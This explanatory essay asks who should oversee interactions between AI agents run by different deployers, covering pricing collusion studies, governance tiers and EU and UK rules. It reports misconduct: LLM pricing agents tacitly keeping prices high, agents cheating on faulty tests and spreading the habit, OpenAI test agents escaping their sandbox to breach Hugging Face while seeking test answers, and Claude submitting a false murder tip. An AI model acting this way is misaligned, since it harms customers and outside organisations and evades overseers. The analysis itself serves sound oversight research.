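# Who watches the interactions between AI agents that no single deployer controls?

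## What does it mean that no one sees the whole system?

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools. It plans a step towards a goal, takes that step (such as searching, filling in a form or messaging someone), reads the result and plans again, with little human input. A chatbot, by contrast, answers and waits. Companies and individuals now use agents to buy, book and negotiate, and the agents interact on websites and markets that none of their owners controls. Each owner can watch its own agent, but some harms come from the way agents affect one another, and inspecting a single agent would not reveal them. These are interaction failures, and it is unsettled who should watch for them.

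Several parties are involved with an agent. The developer trains the model, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. The deployer puts the agent to work and sets its task and permissions. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, and the counterparty is the person, firm or other agent on the other side of an exchange. In practice, these roles can be divided or combined. Nugteren's *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief from the Mila institute in Quebec, gives the example of the coding agent Claude Code, where different parties may control the model, the application around it and the settings in which it runs. A shopper who uses Muse, the consumer agent that Meta introduced in September 2026, is its principal and sets its task, while Meta builds it and limits what it can do.

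*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government, is the most detailed account of the problem so far. It defines a "link" as any channel through which one agent affects another. A link can be a direct message, a tool that two agents both call, a document that both edit or a marketplace where both list goods. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026), which commissioned the report, illustrates the loosest link, a price, in a plain summary with the same title. One seller's agent raises a price by a dollar, another seller's agent does the same, and both keep raising prices without exchanging a message.

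Two protocols standardise the more direct traffic. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools. Whoever runs a tool, such as a price database, puts it behind a server that lists what the tool can do and what input it needs. An agent reads the list and calls the tool in a standard format. Agent2Agent, which came from Google and became a Linux Foundation project in 2025, connects one agent to another. An agent publishes a description of its skills, and other agents send it tasks and get results back. Neither side has to reveal its instructions, its memory or the model it runs on. Neither protocol provides for a third party to receive a copy of what the two ends exchange.

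### Who sets the rules where agents meet

What a deployer can see and stop depends mostly on how much governance the agents share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers according to the least governance shared by any two agents in an interaction.

Under singular governance, one organisation deploys every agent, for example a group of coding agents on a private codebase. The organisation can read every log and message, change any agent's instructions and shut any agent down. In practice, its oversight is limited because agents act faster than reviewers can read, and when a supervising agent stops, the helpers it started may keep running unnoticed. But the organisation doesn't need anyone else's permission to fix these problems.

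Federated governance covers agents from several organisations that interact under rules all the organisations have accepted. The members may write the rules together, or a single host may set them, as Amazon does for the pricing software that competes in its marketplace. A deployer sees everything its own agent does. It sees only how other agents act towards its own, plus whatever the agreement obliges members to share. It can halt its own agent at any moment, but it cannot undo a deal the agent has already closed. If the other side has shipped the goods, the remedy is a dispute process, which moves only as fast as people or the courts. The host, or a body the members set up, could watch all the agents together and pause them, but whether anyone does depends on the agreement.

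In an open environment, such as the public internet, no shared rules bind the agents. A deployer sees only its own end of each exchange, and may be unable to tell who is behind the counterparty or even whether it is an AI agent. The deployer can only stop its own agent or refuse to deal. Reid and colleagues see two ways to respond. A deployer can treat every counterparty as hostile and limit its agent to a few narrow tasks, or it can keep a capable agent and let it deal only with others that follow the same voluntary standards. They call the second option polycentric governance, meaning rule by several independent authorities with none of them supreme, and they judge its infrastructure largely immature.

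A deployer picks its tier by where it sends its agent, but the agent may leave that tier partway through a task. An agent in a well-run marketplace can follow a counterparty's link to the open web while still holding its principal's data and authority to spend.

Reid and colleagues name two problems. A "population-scale monitoring gap" exists when a deployer can see everything its own agents do but not the wider pattern across organisations that they may be part of. "Absence of convening authority" means that no central party has the standing to set rules for the whole population. Nobody can require every agent to carry an identity, order a shutdown across deployments or insist that agents communicate in a form that people can read. Members of a federation can close the monitoring gap if they agree to build shared monitoring tools. In open settings, no platform sits between the participants,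 so nobody is in a position to observe them all, and better tools would cover only those who volunteered to connect to them.

### One purchase, four sets of records

In an invented but ordinary case, a small firm tells its purchasing agent to find a printer for at most $700, with delivery by Friday. The agent finds a comparison tool in a public directory and calls it through the Model Context Protocol. The tool returns a ranked list of three printers. The agent contacts the shop selling the top-ranked one, and the shop's agent checks stock, reads rivals' current prices and quotes $690. After two rounds of messages, the two agents settle on $680. The buyer's agent pays through a payment provider, and the printer arrives on Thursday.

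| Party | Its records contain | Its records lack |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | The instruction and the $700 limit, the call to the tool, the ranking, the messages, the price | How the tool ranked the printers, how the seller's agent arrived at $690, what other buyers paid |
| Operator of the comparison tool | The query, the ranking it returned, the time | The firm behind the query, whether a sale followed, the final price |
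| Seller | The messages, the quote and the data behind it, the order | The buyer's limit, the rival offers the buyer's agent saw, the tool that put this shop first |
| Payment provider | Payer, payee, amount, time and, in some schemes, a flag that an agent paid | The ranking, the negotiation, the alternatives |

Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, already provides the flag in the last row. It lets the merchant and the banks on both sides recognise that an agent, rather than the cardholder, made the purchase.

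Suppose the comparison tool quietly ranks one shop higher than it deserves. Reid and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a tool from an open directory skews its comparisons or harvests data, and there is no review board to remove it. The buyer's log would contain a plausible ranking and a price under the limit, and the seller's would contain a normal sale. An investigator with all four sets of records, and some way to match them, could reconstruct this one purchase, but it would probably still look unremarkable. The skew becomes visible only across thousands of purchases, when the same shop keeps coming out on top without good reason. Finding it therefore requires joining the records along each chain of events and then comparing many such chains. Nugteren calls the present situation fragmented visibility, in which each actor sees only its own portion.

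Real shops often know less than the table suggests. Retailers cannot tie visits by AI agents to sales, according to PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can't Connect Visits to Sales* (2026). Agents also place most of their orders without using the commerce protocols that would identify them. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), a data page from Forter, a company that screens online orders for fraud, reports that agents placed 80% of their orders in the week of 23 November through shops' ordinary web pages, clicking and typing as a shopper would, up from 15% in the week of 7 September. Much of the increase came from Muse, which buys through ordinary pages. Forter first detected Muse in the week of 21 September, and by late November it was placing 53% of all agents' orders on Forter's network.

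That last figure also qualifies the claim that no one sees the whole system. Meta can observe a very large share of shopping agents because it runs them. Forter sees orders across many merchants, and Amazon sees its own marketplace. These views are wide but partial, and the companies have them for business reasons. It is a separate question whether any of them has to look for harm to outsiders.

### To watch, to step in, to answer

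People tend to frame that matter as "who is responsible?", which combines three different duties in one word. Reid and colleagues also use the word in several senses, for causal responsibility for an outcome, for the "operationally responsible humans" who interpret what agents do and intervene, and for the party answerable for each agent.

Someone with a duty to watch must collect and examine information before anything has gone wrong. Someone with a duty to step in must slow, block or reverse activity, but this duty is of little use without the technical means and the legal right to act. A duty to answer applies after harm occurs, when someone must explain it, pay for it or accept a penalty.

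Different parties can hold these duties, and a party may have the means to carry out one but not the others. In the printer case, the directory operator could delist the comparison tool but may never examine its rankings. The payment provider can refuse a payment but knows nothing about the rankings. The buyer may be held responsible for what its agent does to others, though it can see only its own log. *Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points to existing doctrines that could make a principal liable: negligent selection of the agent, negligent supervision of it and, where the principal had enough control, vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for another's wrong.

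Those doctrines depend on tracing a fault or a wrong to a particular principal. They suit a purchasing agent that cheats a supplier much better than two hundred agents that each follow their instructions and together push up a price. Liability gives a principal a reason to watch mainly its own agent, which is the part of the system that somebody already sees.

### How often agents of different owners meet in 2026

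AI agents do not yet interact with each other very often, at least by design. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups to describe the situation in mid-2026. They found that deliberate coordination is rare among the agents firms use for internal work. Firms have several agents but mostly do not connect them, although coding agents do start their own helpers. Agents that face customers follow narrow procedures. Even the more ambitious commercial cases tend to have an agent on only one side. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers and HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates, but the suppliers and most of the carriers are human. This evidence comes from conversations with selected firms, so it is a better guide to the general direction than to how often agents interact.

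Consumers have moved faster because they don't need a risk department's approval. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can check its user in for a flight or work through a company's customer service system, appeared in January 2026. Visa and Stripe launched payment systems for agents at around the same time as Mastercard. Security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents. Muse followed in September. OpenAI announced a rival that same month, a line of personal assistants called dots (Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*).

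Over the Black Friday weekend, Forter counted 197 times as many orders by agents as in the 2025 season, though from a tiny base. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026), citing the New York Times, reports that Stripe recorded $20 million in such orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Stripe's total payments over the same days a year earlier were $40 billion, which would put agents' share at about 0.05%. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) puts agents' share at one order in 6,150.

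Huxiu's *美国黑五消费* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives a much higher estimate of 0.4% of orders and 0.2% of their value. Its share of orders is about 25 times Manic's rate. The two percentages fit poorly with Forter's finding that the average agent order was $218, against $98 for a direct purchase, because larger orders should give agents a bigger share of value than of orders. The counts probably cover different shops and use different definitions of an "agent order", but all of them are below 0.5%.

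Low trust and retailers' restrictions both limit the use of AI shopping agents. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reports that 54% of adults have used AI for some shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Amazon blocks outside agents altogether, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

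None of these figures counts agents that deal with other agents. In most of the orders, an agent dealt with a web page, but software may have set the price on that page minutes earlier. Reid and colleagues note that major retailers already run automated systems that change prices many times a day in response to rivals' live prices. Not all of that software would pass the strict test for an AI agent, but a shopping agent interacts with the software whenever it reads one of those prices. Unless a sale follows, the interaction leaves no order to count.

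## What can go wrong between agents that no single deployer would notice?

In spring 2011 a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley looked on Amazon for a spare copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen followed the two prices and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

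Each rule made sense for the seller that used it. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a few cents. Eisen's best guess is that bordeebook had no copy. It had far more customer ratings than most sellers, so some buyers would pay extra to order from it, and it could then buy profnath's copy and send it to the customer. The 27% markup would cover the purchase and leave a profit.

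The problem came from the two pricing rules acting together. If bordeebook's price starts at P, profnath sets its price to 0.9983 × P, and bordeebook then raises its own to 1.270589 × 0.9983 × P, which is 1.2684 × P. Because the product of the two multipliers is greater than one, each full round raises both prices by about 26.8%. After n rounds, bordeebook's price is P × 1.2684ⁿ, so the number of rounds between two of its prices is the logarithm of their ratio divided by the logarithm of 1.2684.

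An ordinary starting price might be $134.97, the price bordeebook returned to when the episode ended. The peak of $23,698,655.93 was about 175,600 times higher. Dividing the natural logarithm of 175,600 (12.08) by that of the growth factor per round, 1.2684 (0.2378), gives 50.8. So 51 rounds, or about seven weeks at one round a day, would take the textbook from $135 to $23.7 million. Starting at $35.54 would add only six days. The formula also fits what Eisen saw, since eight rounds from the $3,536,675.57 he recorded early on give a price within $50 of the peak.

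Neither seller could have found the problem by studying its own rule, because the outcome also depended on the other seller's multiplier. Had bordeebook added 0.1% instead of 27%, the product of the two multipliers would have been just under one and both prices would have drifted down. Either seller could have stopped the spiral with a price cap, but neither had one. Amazon displayed both prices throughout. On 19 April, the day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's soon followed. These were fixed rules, much simpler than AI agents, but feedback between automated systems can do damage on a larger scale, as it did in the US stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

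### Sellers that learn to keep prices up

Eisen's lab noticed the textbook because its price was absurd. A price that settled 10% too high would have attracted no attention, and economists have shown that pricing software can reach such a price without the sellers agreeing to it.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Two Q-learning programs sold competing products, and each chose among 15 prices in every round. A Q-learning program keeps a table of the estimated profit from each price in each situation and updates the estimates by trial and error. Both programs had access to the previous round's prices. They could not exchange messages, and the researchers did not instruct them to cooperate.

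The researchers scored the result as (π − πN) / (πM − πN), where π is the sellers' average profit, πN is their profit under ordinary competition and πM is their profit if they set prices together as a monopoly. A score of zero means full competition and one means a perfect cartel. The programs usually ended with scores between 0.7 and 0.9. In the baseline case, the score was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four, so adding competitors weakened the effect but did not remove it.

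To find out what held the prices up, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for one round. The other program cut its price in response, and over the next few rounds both returned to roughly the old level. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, which made it unprofitable. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes in its review of this research that the stability of such an outcome depends on timing and on what the sellers can observe.

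The programs took hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, far longer than a real shop could wait. That delay is less of an objection with language models, which are already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to run two sellers in a similar simulated market. In each of 300 rounds, each agent received recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in earlier rounds, and then chose a price. The researchers ran the market 21 times for each version of the instructions.

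Both versions of the prompt included an instruction to seek high long-run profit, and neither mentioned collusion. The first also included an instruction not to do anything to undermine profitability, while the second included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level under both, but were higher under the first. In their notes, the agents often cited avoiding a price war as a reason to keep prices up. A small difference in wording, which a shop owner might choose without thinking about competitors, therefore changed the prices that all customers paid.

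A shop that inspected such an agent would find a lawful goal, no contact with the rival and a healthy profit. To recognise the overcharge, someone would have to compare several sellers' prices with an estimate of what competition would have produced. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark and colleagues, offers some evidence of this from a real market. It found that, where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted pricing software. Even the researchers had no list of which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices.

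Other simulated markets produced subtler forms of coordination. *Institutional AI* describes experiments from 2024 in which language models ran firms and decided how much of several goods to supply. The firms remembered earlier rounds and, without talking to each other, came to specialise in different goods, dividing the market between them. The paper also cites Affonso (2026) on "vertical tacit collusion", in which a platform and its sellers separately learn complementary strategies that exploit the biases of customers' shopping agents. This resembles the comparison tool in the printer example, except that nobody has to rig the ranking on purpose.

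### Groups that behave unlike their members

High prices benefit sellers, but in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli studied a case in which nobody had anything to gain. They had language-model agents, 24 in the main experiments, play a naming game. In each round, two randomly paired agents each picked a name from a list, earning points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters and did not know it belonged to a larger group.

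The groups nonetheless settled on one shared name. When the researchers tested agents individually, before they had any history, some chose between two names about evenly. Groups of these agents still settled on one of the two names much more often than on the other. The agents reacted unevenly to early successes and failures, and repeated encounters magnified the difference. An auditor who tested one fresh agent would have found no bias. Testing the agent with various histories might have revealed the asymmetry, but only if the auditor knew which histories to try.

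Bad conduct can also spread between agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests for their code was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file listing each teammate's code from the previous round and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% cheated.

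Vaid traced that jump to one sentence in the team instructions, rather than to teamwork. The sentence told agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received the same sentence and an empty file, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated. The first-round result therefore came from a fault in the instructions, which a deployer could find by testing one agent.

The cheating later spread between agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and marking the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this. The habit carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If those neighbours had belonged to different companies, each company could have seen its own agent start to cheat but might not have seen where the habit came from.

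*Worse Together* (Paliskara et al., 2026) comes closest to the situation of agents with different principals. In its four simulated settings, agents served users whose requests implicitly competed for the same resources. Giving each user a separate agent produced worse results for the group than having a single agent coordinate for everybody. An agent can serve its own user faithfully and still take something that another user needed more, and its log would show a successful task. The coordinator could see all the requests, which no agent in an open environment can do.

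None of these experiments used agents with separate owners. In three of them the agents had separate interests, but a single research team set up and ran both sides.

| Study | Whose interests the agents served | What a check of one agent alone would find |
|---|---|---|
| Calvano and colleagues | Competing firms, simulated by one team | A program that raises its firm's profit |
| Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer | Competing firms, simulated by one team with one model | Good profits, and notes about avoiding price wars |
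| Ashery and colleagues | None: one team's agents in a game | No preference between two names |
| Vaid | None: one experimenter's agents on shared tasks | Little cheating |
| Paliskara and colleagues | Different users, simulated by one team | An assistant that serves its user |

The experimenters could also read every message and repeat a run with one detail changed, which is how Vaid found the sentence that caused the failure. Real deployers who share a market can do neither, so they would find the same failures harder to diagnose.

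### Who knew what in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing its models' hacking skills in an environment it had meant to seal off from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents were looking for the answers to their test. For a week, neither company knew everything that had happened.

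OpenAI held the records of the test runs and its own internal systems. Hugging Face held the records of the intruder's actions on its servers, which covered more than 17,000 events. A third company, which OpenAI's report calls "Organization 1", hosted a customer's account where the agents had stored files.

The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, shut it down and reported it to the police. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, the company said that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish. It could list the attacker's actions in detail but did not know which model was responsible.

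The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, instead dates this first contact to 16 July, drawing on a talk that OpenAI gave in August.

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its internal systems. Staff linked the activity to a test run but saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. It added that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server and the same Organization 1 account. OpenAI then realised that the two companies were probably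 investigating the same incident. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face had already stopped the activity and begun to reconstruct it.

Finding the match took only a few credentials, a server name and an account. But nobody had the job of comparing the two companies' records, and a conversation between them on 17 July had not revealed the match. It emerged because OpenAI needed a favour while cleaning up. Other companies also depended on OpenAI to tell them. By 28 July, it had counted four accounts on four outside services that its agents had used during the incident.

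The intrusion shows what happens when the evidence of an agent's conduct is split between two organisations and no one combines it. All the agents belonged to one company, so it is not an example of different owners' agents causing harm together. With several owners, there would be more records to combine, and no single company could eventually assemble all the records from the agents' side.

### A false tip that lay unread for 81 days

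A smaller incident went undetected for much longer. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude submitted the form on the page, indicating that it might have information about a real case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police system marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

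The police had no sign that an AI model had written the tip, and Anthropic did not notice the incident in its own record of the test. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), an article on a small news site, dates Anthropic's discovery to 28 September, 72 days after the event. Anthropic had begun to review old test records in July but left the tests it considered lower-risk until last. It informed the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had therefore held a false witness statement for 81 days without knowing it was false, including nine days after Anthropic found out. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic said it had told the police as soon as it finished its technical review.

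The tip was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. The report groups them into four kinds: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, notified each agency involved and briefed the White House.

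In Philadelphia, at least, the impact was low because a spam filter on the receiving side held back the tip, not because of Anthropic's monitoring. The other organisations also learned of these cases from Anthropic. An agent identifier is a credential that shows which agent is acting and who is responsible for it. Without one, a website owner who receives a form sees only the form and can't tell which company to ask for an explanation. Anthropic's account is therefore the only broad view of these incidents, and it covers only what Anthropic looked for and found.

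### What one careful deployer could have caught

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that anyone needs a new overseer, because the two companies' incidents, though they involved real systems, began with agents that a single company ran and could inspect. Anthropic could have read its test records sooner, or forbidden the model to submit any form. Its instructions prohibited purchases, logins and submitting "anything destructive", but not submitting ordinary forms. In a separate review of its earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that each involved a single copy of Claude that never tried to coordinate with other agents. Better supervision by the deployer would address those cases.

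The Hugging Face case gives the sceptic even more support, because OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble beforehand (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 27 June an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to a test whose agents were leaving one another messages in a shared software store. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline and tightened access, and OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, four days before the compromise of Hugging Face began. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not yet understand the significance of the messages. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

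OpenAI could have prevented the harm using its own records, but once the harm had happened, those records were not enough to identify whose agents had caused it. An outside overseer might have shortened the second delay by a few days, but to affect the first delay it would have needed to be inside OpenAI's research systems.

The experiments have limits. Simulated sellers face a few rivals and steady demand, whereas real shops face new entrants and customers who leave. GPT-4 and the models in the naming game are also several generations old. Newer models might be better at tacit coordination or more inclined to avoid it, and the older results are not enough to tell which.

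Capping prices, testing agents with realistic instructions and reading logs promptly would have prevented several of the failures described here, at modest cost. These measures would do less to prevent quietly inflated prices. A seller could read its agent's notes, as Fish and her colleagues did, and learn that the agent was avoiding a price war. But the seller earns more from the higher prices, so it has little reason to look, and the customers who pay them can't see the notes.

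## Who has a duty to watch such interactions today?

If a seller has no reason of its own to watch these interactions, whether anyone does depends mostly on law and contract. As of December 2026, the European Union, the United Kingdom, Singapore and the United States all have rules, guidance or standards work that bears on AI agents. Nearly all of it deals with an organisation's own product or its own use of one. None of the four has given any body the general task of watching how different deployers' agents affect one another. The closest equivalent is in finance, where a Bank of England committee already has to look for risks to the financial system as a whole.

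### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, has no legal category for agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as an AI system built on a separately regulated model, so one product can create duties for the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer. A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name. OpenAI provides models, and a software firm that builds a recruitment agent on one of them provides a system. A deployer uses the system in the course of its work. Someone who sends an agent to buy a birthday present is not a deployer and has no duties under the Act.

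The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These are safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for listed sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring and education. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that most agents count as AI systems but many are not high-risk. The list covers an agent that screens CVs but not retail pricing or ordinary shopping, so neither the agent that bought the printer nor the one that sold it would be high-risk.

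The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, build in logging and make human oversight possible. Once the system is on the market, Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data on how it performs, to check that it still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, this monitoring must include "an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems" (Article 72(2)). Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the provider about risks they find.

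Article 72(2) is the Act's most direct reference to this kind of harm, but it only requires a provider to establish whether its own product still complies, not whether several providers' products together cause harm. Suppose ten employers screen applicants with agents from ten different providers, and the applicants write their applications with agents of their own. Each provider could study how machine-written applications change its own product's rankings, and might find that its agent favours text from a particular model. It could not discover that all ten agents reject the same people and together shut them out of work, because it has no right to the other nine providers' data and their customers have no duty to share any with it. Each provider would see a normal rejection rate, even if some applicants had received ten separate refusals.

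National market surveillance authorities could in principle combine information from many companies, because providers must report serious incidents to them. But a provider reports only what it has already linked to its own system. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that agents complicate the division of enforcement between the national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and that intermittent oversight does not equip regulators to follow agents or intervene. A July 2026 amendment enlarged the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), but the Act still regulates models and systems one by one.

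### What applies now and what lawmakers postponed

The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the main dates. Its preamble attributes this to delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models: documentation and, for the most capable models, assessment of systemic risk | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 |
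| Transparency, including telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Providers and deployers of systems for the listed high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Providers and deployers of high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

Article 72 has formally applied since August 2026, because the amended *Article 113*, which sets the dates, does not list its chapter among those postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and lawmakers postponed both the rules that define those systems and the requirements that the monitoring has to check. In practice, no provider has to analyse interactions under Article 72(2) before December 2027. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The amendment removed its power to impose a compulsory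 template.

Some agents will stay exempt for longer. If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date, further units of the same type are exempt until their design changes significantly. This rule suits a medical scanner better than an agent, because an agent's behaviour can change as it accumulates memory or meets new counterparties, even if its design doesn't. Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift, and they conclude that a high-risk agent whose drift cannot be traced does not currently meet the Act's requirements.

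The transparency duties do apply, as the law firm Cobalt stresses in its summary of the amendment. However, they protect humans. A company must make sure that people know when they are talking to its AI system, but it has no such duty to another company's agent. It is also unclear whether the duty would have helped the Philadelphia police, who received a form and had no conversation.

### Collusion in the code of practice

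Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" from their models and report serious incidents. These duties already apply. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how providers can comply.

The code does cover interaction between agents. Its safety chapter lists collusion with other AI systems, and miscoordination or conflict with them, among the model tendencies that could cause systemic risk. A developer that follows the code should therefore consider these tendencies when it assesses a model. It could test copies of the model in a simulated market, much as Fish and her colleagues did with GPT-4, and add the public versions of rivals' models.

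The developer can't reproduce the instructions, tools and memories that thousands of deployers have given their agents. After release, it sees only the traffic that passes through its own service, which is one side of most exchanges. The code also focuses on large-scale harm rather than harms like an extra 10% on the price of a printer. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

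Meta, which runs Muse, the busiest shopping agent on Forter's network, declined to sign the code in July 2025. It must still meet the Act's requirements for its models, but it has not committed to the code's list of tendencies. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that, even for signatories, relying on standards and codes gives companies wide discretion and could weaken the constraints on agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, the AI Office had published no guidance specific to agents by early 2026.

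### Marketplaces and tool makers

A marketplace can see how its sellers interact, and its contracts usually let it intervene. Amazon's pricing policy allows it to compare sellers' prices and remove an offer far above recent prices, a rule that would now cover a $23 million textbook. But Amazon wrote the policy for itself and decides when to use it, and a customer who overpays has no contractual right to make Amazon check prices.

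The EU's Digital Services Act goes further by requiring platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Amazon's store, to assess at least once a year the systemic risks that arise from their design and use. The assessment must cover automated exploitation of the service and effects on fundamental rights, which the law says include consumer protection. This is one of the few rules that require a private company to look for harm arising from the conduct of many independent users. It applies much more clearly to illegal goods and fake reviews than to lawful but inflated prices. The law also bars member states from imposing a general duty to monitor on platforms, and no platform has to keep monitoring an agent after it moves to another website.

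Makers of tools have lighter duties. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that supplies a tool for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the provider on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Lawmakers postponed this rule with the others, and it exempts most free and open-source tools. Such an agreement also requires the two companies to know each other, so none exists when an agent finds a comparison tool in a public directory halfway through a task. Since September 2026, another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, but a ranking that quietly favours one shop does not count as one.

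The operator of a directory can remove a bad tool under its own terms, but the AI Act does not require it to examine the tools it lists. Payment networks require banks and merchants by contract to control fraud, but the networks never see the rankings.

### Financial supervisors

British financial regulators have given the most thought to harm that no single firm can see. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), carried out for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), examined how AI could change retail finance. The FCA supervises the conduct of financial firms, mainly firm by firm. Each firm answers for its own services, including those that use AI, and named senior managers answer for their parts of the firm.

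Mills would keep that foundation but considers it insufficient because, when the supplier of a widely used model updates it, each bank or insurer may notice only a change too small to prompt any action. The pattern appears only when someone compares the firms, and by then many customers may have lost out. Customers' own agents could also cause harm, even if each does its job well. If enough people let agents move their savings to whichever account pays best, money could flow continuously between banks and change how they price their accounts.

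The review's sixth recommendation is an "agentic supervisory model", in which firms would send the FCA timely, structured data on outcomes. The FCA's AI tools would search that data across firms for patterns in prices, complaints and trading, and map which firms depend on the same models and suppliers. The tools could prepare an information request or flag an outlier, but human supervisors would decide whether to intervene. Of the arrangements discussed here, this would come closest to closing the population-scale monitoring gap.

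It is still only a proposal, and decisions rest with the FCA's board and executive. Mills acknowledges that existing reporting may not supply the data, and that smaller firms would need simpler systems or more time. The proposal may also miss some systems, because the FCA regulates only specified financial activities, and a general-purpose assistant that steers people towards certain savings accounts may not carry out any of them. Mills recommends that the FCA's регulatory boundary be reviewed within three to six months, and wants the FCA to consider asking the government for stronger powers. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expects the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice and leave the rules on senior managers unchanged.

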